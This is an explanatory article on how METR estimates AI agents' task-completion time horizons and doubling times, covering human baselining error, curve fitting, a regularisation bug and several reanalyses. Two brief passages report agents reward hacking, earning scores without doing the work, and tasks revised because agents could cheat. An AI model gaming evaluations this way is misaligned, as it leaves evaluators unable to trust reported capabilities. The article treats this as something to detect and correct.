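# Uncertainty in AI time-horizon estimates and their doubling times

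## What a time horizon is and how it is calculated

A time horizon measures what an AI agent can do in units of human working time. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act, for example by running commands and editing files. An agent has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, does better on shorter tasks and does worse on longer ones. The nonprofit METR devised the measure and keeps a running record of its estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines the horizon for any success rate. Every agent therefore also has an 80% horizon, which is shorter. People usually quote the 50% horizon, and "time horizon" without a percentage means that one.

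In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. This means that an agent running on GPT-4 had about a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an estimated horizon of 214 minutes. Both estimates use TH1.1, the second version of METR's set of test tasks. On the original version, TH1.0, the estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, so a horizon is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

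METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 and has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Private philanthropies supply most of its money. The large AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in return for help testing their models.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025 as a replacement for ordinary benchmarks, which new models max out within a year or two and whose scores can't be compared with one another. No single test could rank GPT-2, from 2019, against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, but their time horizons can be compared. On TH1.0, GPT-2 has a horizon of 2 seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of 56 minutes. The paper credits Richard Ngo with proposing in 2023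 that AI be graded by amounts of human time, and METR added a way to measure this.

### What the number does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean, as many readers assume, that an AI can work unattended for two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages. In a note for METR about nine months after the paper, one of its main authors defined the time horizon better, as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

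A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance on each task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore reflects differences between tasks of similar length more than luck on any one task.

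A set of short tasks does not count as one long task if different people could do them separately. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, are not a thousand-hour task. METR has in mind long tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Finally, a time horizon depends on the kind of tasks and people used to measure it. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on TH1.0, but its estimated horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, according to the METR note. The people METR times are new to each task, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would probably finish sooner.

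### The tasks, and the versions of the suite

Kwa and colleagues built TH1.0 from 170 tasks drawn from three sources. They wrote 66 of the tasks themselves and called them software atomic actions (SWAA). Each is a single step in a programmer's work that takes 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. These tasks were included mainly so that models from before 2023 could complete some of the set. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection whose tasks take people between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and METR assigns each a length of eight hours.

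Among the tasks, looking up simple facts on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting parts of a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. A computer scores every task.

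METR released TH1.1 on 29 January 2026. It added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could cheat. The main improvement was in long tasks, of which the suite had few.

| | TH1.0 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| AI models with an estimate at the January 2026 release | 33 | 14 |
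| Horizon of GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so a trend line labeled TH1.1 that starts in 2019 still uses TH1.0 values for its earliest points.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so TH1.1 figures published in January and April can differ for the same model and tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Rounding may explain some of the difference between these figures and those in the January table, and the correction may explain the rest.

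Within weeks of TH1.1's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents were solving most of its longest tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some that take people far longer than anything in the original suite and some that are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week. That figure is third-hand and is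 not directly comparable with TH1.1 figures, which were measured differently.

### From a timed task to a projected date

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. For TH1.0 it used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Each task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts or, where METR has no reliable timing, usually an expert's estimate. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits quantities that differ by multiples, since two hours is twice one hour and half of four.

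Agents then attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now launches six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Staff also review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns the score without doing the work.

METR next fits a success curve to each agent's results. The curve estimates the agent's probability of success on a task from how long the task takes humans, and the time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50%.

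The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1. METR uses a logistic curve and so assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human divides the agent's odds by the same factor. Suppose that factor is two and the agent's 50% horizon is one hour. On two-hour tasks its odds are 1 to 2, a 33% chance of success. On four-hour tasks they are 1 to 4, or 20%, and on half-hour tasks 2 to 1, or 67%.

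The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach it. Doubling 1 three times gives 8, so the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling covers the same distance, so one minute is as far from two minutes as one hour is from two hours. The tasks in TH1.0 range from one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings, and on an ordinary scale almost all of them would be crowded at the left edge.

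The method works only if human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the public announcement of the measure, called human time strongly predictive, and in the paper its logarithm accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in average success rates. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that every doubling adds the same difficulty, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes falls within this range, where a small gain in ability can produce a large gain in the time horizon.

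Each horizon has a 95% interval, which for GPT-4 on TH1.1 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. METR calculates the interval by recomputing the horizon thousands of times on randomly resampled data (a procedure called the bootstrap) and discarding the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The interval shows how much the estimate might have changed with a different sample of similar tasks and runs. It does not account for any systematic error in the human completion times METR uses.

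METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and its slope gives the doubling time. For example, between just two models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes in 29 months. That is a factor of 61, or about 5.9 doublings, which makes one doubling every 4.9 months.

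METR fits its trend line to many models, and the doubling time depends on which ones it includes. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months for 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is closer to what METR later found using TH1.1 and models released since 2023.

The last step extends the line to a horizon that no agent has yet reached. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, one month of full-time work. That is 47 times GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes, or five and a half doublings. At 4.9 months per doubling, reaching it would take 27 months, which gives a date of November 2027. The paper's central estimate, based on TH1.0 and the slower seven-month trend, was mid-2029. Both dates assume that the line stays straight. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and the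 gap between test tasks and real work, neither of which is included in their chart of projected dates.

The chain therefore produces four quantities, each with its own error: the human time of a task, the time horizon of an agent, the doubling time of the trend, and the projected date. An error in one can affect the others differently. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, the true horizons would all be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. The projected date would move back by one doubling time, or about five months in the example above. If METR had overestimated the human times of only the long tasks, the trend line would be too steep, and the error in the projected date would grow with the length of the extrapolation.

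## Timing people on the tasks, and the error in those times

METR's baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to a university in the world's top 100, according to Kwa and colleagues. METR times each baseliner, who gets the same written instructions as the agent and submits an answer to the same automatic scorer. METR keeps the time only if the answer reaches the target score, so failed attempts have no effect on the task's human time.

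METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and two others give up after six hours each. METR takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, about 2 hours 27 minutes, as the human time and ignores the failed attempts. Failed agent runs do count, because each one lowers the agent's success rate.

Leaving out failed human attempts hardly matters for the short SWAA tasks, because 236 of 249 attempts in TH1.0 succeeded. On HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 succeeded, so METR based the human times for its longer tasks on about half of the attempts.

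The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and their pass mark is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

### Tasks that nobody has timed

When nobody has completed a task, either because nobody tried or because everyone who tried failed, METR has to estimate how long it would take a person. This applied to 21 tasks in TH1.0, about 12% of the suite. In TH1.1 the share is 29%, or about 66 tasks, according to Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data. Their count also includes tasks whose timings METR judged invalid, for example because too few people succeeded.

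Most of the long tasks have estimated rather than measured times. In TH1.1, METR reported measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in TH1.0. Estimates set the length of the other 84% of long tasks in TH1.1 and of roughly 20% of the shorter ones.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a task of one working month would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the time METR's baseliners spent on TH1.0, and some of those attempts would fail. The problem is worse for the November 2026 suite because its tasks are much longer.

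### How large the error is

Alexander Barry measured the error in TH1.1's human times for METR in March 2026. For timed attempts, he took the tasks that more than one person had completed, treated each task's geometric mean time as its true length, and measured how far each attempt was from it. For estimates, he used tasks that METR had estimated before timing people on them.

Barry assumed that the errors multiply the true time (for example, doubling it) rather than add hours to it. He modelled them as log-normal, so the natural logarithm of recorded time divided by true time follows a bell curve centred on zero. The spread is the standard deviation of that curve. He got a spread of 0.78 for a single timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate.

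In a bell curve, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. For a timed attempt, 1.28 × 0.78 = 1.0, and e^1.0 = 2.7. For an estimate, 1.28 × 1.05 = 1.34, and e^1.34 = 3.8. Barry rounds these to 3 and 4, so 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length in either direction, and 80% of estimates within a factor of about four.

For a task that truly takes eight hours, 80% of single attempts would therefore take between 3 and 22 hours, and 80% of estimates would be between 2 and 31 hours. One estimate in twenty would be too high or too low by a factor of nearly eight or more.

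When METR has several successful attempts at a task, averaging their times shrinks the spread by the square root of the number of attempts. Two successes bring it down from 0.78 to 0.55, and 80% of such averages fall within a factor of two. Averaging can't reduce the error this way when a task's time was estimated rather than measured.

The spread of 1.05 for estimates may also be too small. Barry could check estimates only on tasks that someone had finished, while METR relies on them mainly for tasks that nobody has, which are probably harder to judge. In an online comment, Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured time. A spread of 1.05 would put 70% within that range. To get 60%, the spread would have to be about 1.3, and the range that covers 80% of estimates would widen from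 a factor of four to a factor of five. This is weak evidence, because it is a second-hand recollection.

### Why random errors don't cancel

If METR records times that are too long for some tasks and too short for others, the errors mostly cancel out among mid-length tasks, but not among the longest ones, because long tasks are rare.

A hypothetical suite has 100 tasks that truly take four hours and ten that truly take 16. One in ten time estimates is four times too long, one in ten is four times too short, and the rest are right. Ten of the four-hour tasks and eight of the 16-hour tasks are then recorded as taking 16 hours, so more than half of the tasks recorded at 16 hours really take four. No underestimates offset these overestimates, because the suite has no 64-hour tasks that could be recorded as 16.

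If some tasks recorded as taking 16 hours really take about four, an agent that can handle four-hour tasks will complete many of them, and those successes will be fitted as successes at 16 hours. Only the strongest agents complete enough long tasks for this to matter, so the error inflates their 50% horizons but barely changes those of weaker agents.

The 80% horizon moves the other way, and for all agents. Take an agent whose odds of success halve each time the length of a task doubles. At its 50% horizon, it has a 20% chance on a task that really takes four times its recorded time and an 80% chance on one that really takes a quarter of it, which still averages 50%. At its 80% horizon, the corresponding chances are 50% and 94%, which average 72%. A task that is easier than its recorded time suggests raises the agent's chance only a little, because it would probably have passed anyway, while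 a harder one lowers it a lot. Its success rate at that recorded length therefore drops below 80%, and the fitted 80% horizon comes out too short.

### Capping the long tasks at eight hours

Barry tried two ways of estimating how much this matters, mostly on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. That model had the longest 50% horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes on TH1.1.

The simpler method counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Barry thought there were good reasons to believe several tasks take at least that long, so the cap should remove the worst overestimates without pushing times far below their true values. The cap lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%, while older models and 80% horizons changed less.

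Barry pointed out that some models kept a horizon above eight hours even though no task in the capped suite was longer than that. He concluded that a few greatly overestimated tasks were not producing the long horizons. This is fair, but a horizon beyond the longest task depends on extrapolating the curve past the data. As Barry acknowledged, the cap also does not correct the time for a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

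### Adding error in order to subtract it

The error in the human times can't be removed directly, so his other method, simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), adds more error and measures how the horizons change. It then extrapolates backwards to estimate what the horizons would be with no error.

1. Barry fixed the amount of error already in the data. For an estimated task the variance (the square of the spread) is 1.05², and for a timed task it is 0.78² divided by the number of successful attempts. He assumed no error in the SWAA tasks, which METR had timed differently and which barely affect the results.
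2. He added random error of the same kind to the human times. A multiplier, λ (lambda), sets the amount, and λ = 1 adds as much variance as the data already contain. For each value of λ he made 200 altered copies of the data.
3. He recalculated the time horizon on every copy and divided it by the original horizon.
4. He fitted a curve to these ratios, of the form e^(βλ), where β (beta) measures how strongly the horizon responds to error.
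5. He set λ to −1, which stands for taking away the error that was there to begin with. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by e^(−β).

For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon is about 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% shorter than before the correction. This implies a β of 0.45, so doubling the error variance in the human times lengthened the horizon by 57% on average.

When Barry added as much error as the data already contain, the results varied widely around the average, with the middle 95% running from no change to a horizon 150% longer. The last step also relies on the fitted curve where no data can exist, and he warned readers not to put too much weight on the figure. For the strongest models, he put the likely reduction at around 30% but could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. For Opus 4.6, that range would mean a horizon between 4 hours 48 minutes and the original 12 hours.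 He said error in the human times was the part of the analysis he was least sure of.

Three other curve shapes gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, a narrower range than the same curves gave before the correction. This suggests that the corrected horizon doesn't depend much on the choice of curve. It doesn't test the size of the error, because all of the curves used the same spreads of 0.78 and 1.05.

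The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Barry's rough estimate for 80% horizons in general was a 20% increase, with anything from 0 to 50% possible.

For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon. If this is right, METR's trend line is slightly too steep, because only its latest points are too high. On a line drawn from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, lowering Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes lengthens the doubling time by about 9%. On a line that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon on TH1.1 is one hour, the same change lengthens it by more than 20%. An error in the last point changes the doubling time more when the line is short, so doubling times calculated only from recent models are affected most.

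### Counting the failed attempts

On 29 November 2026, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) posted a different reanalysis of the human times, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, on the online forum LessWrong. ErnestScribbler objected that METR treats each human time as precisely known. METR ignores failed attempts, often averages only a few successful ones and uses a rough estimate when nobody succeeds. The reanalysis carried the resulting uncertainty through to the horizons and then to the doubling times. ErnestScribbler disclosed that AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public along with its documentation.

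Including the uncertainty in human times made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. This is less than one might expect from Barry's spreads, because errors on individual tasks partly average out across a suite, and because METR's intervals were already very wide, since tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty for AI. The variances of independent errors add, so a 14% wider interval means that uncertainty in human times contributes about 30% as much variance as the sources METR already counts.

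A systematic error is far more serious, because it doesn't average out. If METR's baseliners were all faster than the skilled professionals they represent, every human time would be too short and every horizon too low. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be anything from 52 minutes to 4 hours 36 minutes. Barry's spread gives a similar factor of 2.2 for one standard deviation of 0.78.

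Nathan Witkin made a common complaint in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is small, and graduates of top universities are not typical programmers. But if they are faster than typical programmers, the bias makes AI look weaker than it is, because a task that METR counts as one hour would take a typical programmer longer. The complaint therefore gives good reason to doubt the exact horizons but little reason to think they are too high.

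The third result is that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. When METR counts only successes, it tends to time the people who happened to be quick, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In the example at the start of this section, the two people who gave up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. Even if they had finished at six hours, the geometric mean of all four times would be 3 hours 50 minutes instead of 2 hours 27 minutes.

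Barry's correction lowers the horizons of the strongest agents, and this one raises them by roughly the same amount. The two analyses use different methods, so multiplying their results would not give a reliable net figure. Together they leave it unclear whether METR's human times make the best agents look too strong or too weak.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, because raising all the horizons by a similar factor barely changes the slope of the trend line. Even if the earliest model's horizon had risen by 28% and the latest one's by 47%, the gap between them would have grown by only a fifth of a doubling. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 5.9 doublings apart on TH1.1, so the slope would change by about 3%.

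METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that could break this pattern and that the author could not test for. The recorded times of long tasks would then be too short compared with those of short tasks, and the trend line would be too flat. If the people who did the tasks of several hours were twice as fast as those who did the tasks of a few minutes, GPT-5's horizon measured against the slower group would be 428 minutes instead of 214. That would add one doubling to the 5.9 since GPT-4 and shorten the doubling time between the two models from 4.9 months to 4.2. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data that would settle the question.

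### Newcomers and maintainers

The largest known difference in task times between groups of people comes mostly from familiarity with the code, not talent. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers of METR's own software and outside contractors with no experience of it took to make a small set of changes to it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

AI agents did worse on these tasks than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. This supports METR's practice of timing people who are new to a task, because an agent also starts without knowing the project. It also shows how much a horizon depends on whose times are used. If the same ratio of contractors' to maintainers' times held across TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes would be equivalent to between 12 and 43 minutes of a maintainer's time. These shorter figures are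 a better starting point for a company estimating how much of its experienced staff's work an agent can do. However, the ratio comes from a small number of tasks in one organisation's code, so applying it elsewhere is guesswork.

The ratio between newcomers' and maintainers' times affects the doubling time only if it changes with task length, and it probably does. A newcomer has to learn how the code works before fixing even a trivial bug, and that learning takes up a smaller part of a job that lasts several days. Horizons measured in maintainers' time would then start much lower than METR's and grow faster.

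Kwa and colleagues found a hint of this in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source projects. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. When they calculated horizons from those times, the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suggested that the benchmark's times may understate how long contractors would need, especially on the easier problems, which would make the horizons of weaker models too short and the trend too steep. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the human times may explain only part of the gap.

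## Fitting a success curve to one agent's results

Once every task has a human time, METR fits a success curve to an agent's passes and failures and reads the horizon off the curve. Kwa and colleagues set out the formula in 2025, and METR follows the same method for TH1.1. The formula gives p, the probability that the agent succeeds on a task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's human time, and ln is the natural logarithm, which uses base e (about 2.718) instead of base 2. h and β (beta) describe the agent, and METR estimates both from the agent's results. When a task's human time equals h, the exponent is zero, e^0 is 1 and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

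The expression β(ln h − ln t) is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The success curve is therefore a straight line when log odds are plotted against log human time, with slope −β and a value of zero at the horizon h.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.9 per natural-log unit. A 15-minute task is one-eighth as long as the horizon, so the log odds of success are 0.9 × ln 8 = 1.87, which gives about an 87% chance. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the log odds are −0.9 × ln 4 = −1.25 and the chance is about 22%.

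### Two units for the slope

METR's publications give slopes in two different units. In his March 2026 analysis for METR, Barry calculates the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is correct only if β is a slope per natural-log unit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on TH1.0. Its slopes are per doubling of task length, because it equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds for each doubling, and e^0.25 is 1.28.

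Dividing a slope per doubling by ln 2 (0.693) gives the slope per natural-log unit, so the average of 0.6 becomes 0.87. Putting 0.6 straight into Barry's formula gives an 80% horizon ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. The correct slope, 0.87, gives one about five times shorter, which agrees with the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues measured.

A slope can be so shallow that the horizon means very little. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the AI models had slopes below 0.25 per doubling. One benchmark with a shallow slope consists of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By METR's extrapolation, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), far longer than any in the benchmark. A horizon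 that long would show only that video length has little to do with difficulty.

### Finding the curve that fits best

METR looks for the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. It measures this with the weighted log-likelihood:

sum over all tasks of w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

S is the share of the agent's runs on a task that succeeded, p is the probability from the formula, and w is the task's weight. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every result lowers the total, and an improbable result lowers it more. The best curve has the total closest to zero. METR fits each agent separately, so one agent's horizon does not depend on how the others performed.

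The weight is w = 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the task's family. One HCAST family consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can fill in one can probably fill in others. TH1.1 has 79 families of one to 20 tasks each. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. With equal weights it would count as much as 16. The square root is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. Barry found that removing the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

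### Why an easy failure matters so much

The table shows how much one run lowers the log-likelihood, before weighting, for the agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9 per natural-log unit.

| Human time of the task | Probability of success | Taken off by a success | Taken off by a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.7% | 0.003 | 5.9 |
| 15 minutes | 87% | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
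| 8 hours | 22% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

A failure on a ten-second task takes off more than 20 times as much as a failure on an eight-hour task. S averages over an agent's runs, so one failure in six runs takes off a sixth as much, but the ratio between the two tasks is the same.

Flattening the curve reduces the penalty for the failure with the least loss of fit elsewhere. If the slope drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and the horizon stays at two hours, the predicted probability of success on the ten-second task drops to 98%, and the failure lowers the log-likelihood by 4.0 instead of 5.9. Each success on a 15-minute task then lowers it by 0.11 more than before, so it takes about 18 of them to offset one failed ten-second run.

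For a strong agent, a flatter curve means a longer 50% horizon. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than the agent's horizon, so its results fix the curve's height somewhere in the middle of the range of task lengths, and METR extends the line from there to 50%. Suppose an agent succeeds on 86% of one-hour tasks, which is a log odds of 1.8. The line reaches 50% at 7.4 hours if the slope is 0.9 and at 9.5 hours if it is 0.8. For a weak agent that succeeds on 14% of one-hour tasks, the same change of slope shortens the horizon from 8.1 minutes to 6.3.

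Barry showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record on TH1.1 so that the agent had solved every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the new record was better than the real one. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve was much steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

A measure of ability should not go down when performance improves, but a horizon estimated from a logistic curve can. This happens because the curve has thin tails and so predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, which real agents sometimes fail. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results constrain the curve at the long end. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose horizon dropped substantially in the test, probably because its horizon was the closest to the 30-hour limit.

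The shortest tasks may not be the main reason the curve for Opus 4.6 flattened. Barry found that removing the SWAA tasks, which all take 30 seconds or less, changed horizons by less than 10%. This suggests that failures on HCAST tasks of a few minutes did more to flatten the curve. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9 per natural-log unit, failing a five-minute task still lowers the log-likelihood sharply, by about 4.5.

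### The regularisation error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also flattened every curve by mistake. It maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus β², instead of the log-likelihood alone. Statisticians use this kind of penalty, called regularisation, to stop a fit from producing extreme values when data are scarce. METR's version pulled slopes towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success. Barry considered this poorly motivated.

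The log-likelihood is nearly level around its maximum, so even a small reward for a flatter curve can move the estimate. Lowering the slope from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces β² from 0.81 to 0.64, so METR's code would score the flatter curve higher as long as it lowered the log-likelihood by less than 0.017.

The error raised the horizons of strong agents and lowered those of weak ones, for the same reason as in the example of one-hour tasks. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR left the penalty in its code but raised the weight on the log-likelihood from 10 to 100,000, so the penalty no longer has any practical effect.

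The rounded figures that Lee later listed fit this pattern, because they give GPT-4 a slightly longer horizon than METR's January table does and GPT-5 a shorter one. The doubling time between those two models would be 5.3 months with Lee's figures, compared with 4.9 months with METR's, although rounding accounts for part of the difference.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the regularisation between 0.01 and 0.2 and concluded that the trend was not sensitive to it. But none of those settings removed the penalty altogether. The strongest agent in the paper, which ran on OpenAI's o3, also had a horizon of only 110 minutes on a suite that extended to 30 hours, so there were plenty of longer tasks to constrain its curve. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which left few longer tasks to constrain its curve, so the 2025 finding may not hold for agents this strong.

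### Other curves for Opus 4.6

After finding one mistake, Barry asked how much the horizon would change under other reasonable curves. He tried eleven alternatives on TH1.1.

Three of them keep the logistic shape and change what METR assumes about the agent. One gives every agent the same slope instead of estimating a slope for each. Another multiplies every probability of success by 0.995, so the agent has at least a 1 in 200 chance of failing even a trivial task. Barry took this ceiling from research on human reliability, which puts failure on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, though he said he had not considered the exact number carefully. With the ceiling, a failure on the ten-second task in the example takes off 4.9 instead of 5.9. The third keeps this ceiling and also assumes that an agent's runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

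Two alternatives to the logistic curve have different shapes. The Cauchy curve, p = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, has much thicker tails. If x is 5.9, the log odds from the ten-second task, the Cauchy curve gives the agent a 5% chance of failing, compared with 0.3% on the logistic curve, so failing an easy task is much less surprising. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, which doctors and engineers use to study how long patients or machines last. It treats a task as a stretch of time that the agent has to survive without failing.

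Barry also fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares, which minimises the squared gap between predicted and actual success rates. The squared gap cannot exceed 1. Lowering the slope from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the squared gap on the failed ten-second task by only 3%, but reduces the log-likelihood penalty by a third, so that failure flattens the curve much less under least squares.

The remaining four methods make no assumption about the curve's overall shape. They include a rolling average of the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length, and local regression (LOESS), which fits a short straight line around each point. These methods follow the data closely but can be unreliable when there are few long tasks. LOESS and the rolling average do not force the success rate to fall as tasks get longer. When Barry added error to the human times, the LOESS curve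 for Opus 4.6 sometimes never crossed 50%, so it gave no horizon.

The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across all these methods. For four of them, Barry published a horizon corrected for error in the human times, along with the percentage change from the correction. Dividing out that change gives the uncorrected horizons below, accurate to about ten minutes.

| Curve | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 on TH1.1, before correcting the human times |
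|---|---|
| Logistic, with a slope for each agent (METR's method) | 12 hours |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 99.5% | 11 hours 15 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 hours 10 minutes |
| Logistic, with one slope for all agents | 8 hours 20 minutes |

METR's method gave the longest horizon of the four. Barry found that most reasonable changes reduced the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, so METR's choice of curve has probably made the strongest agents look somewhat better than they are. But the estimates generally stayed inside METR's 95% intervals, and the changes affected other models less. Barry warned that he had not spent much time on any one curve and that some might contain mistakes.

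### Testing the curves on tasks left out of the fit

A curve can match the results it was fitted to and still predict badly. To compare the curves fairly, Barry used a test called leave-one-family-out cross-validation. For each pair of an AI model and a task family:

1. He removed all of the model's runs on that family.
2. He fitted the curve to the model's remaining runs.
3. He used the curve to predict how often the model would succeed on the tasks he had removed.
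4. He measured the error in two ways, by the squared gap and by the log-likelihood.

He then combined the errors across families using square-root weighting similar to METR's. He removed whole families because the tasks in a family are so alike. If he had removed one crossword and left the others in, the results on those others would have been strong evidence about the result he was trying to predict.

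The logistic curve with one shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions had higher errors that were similar to one another.

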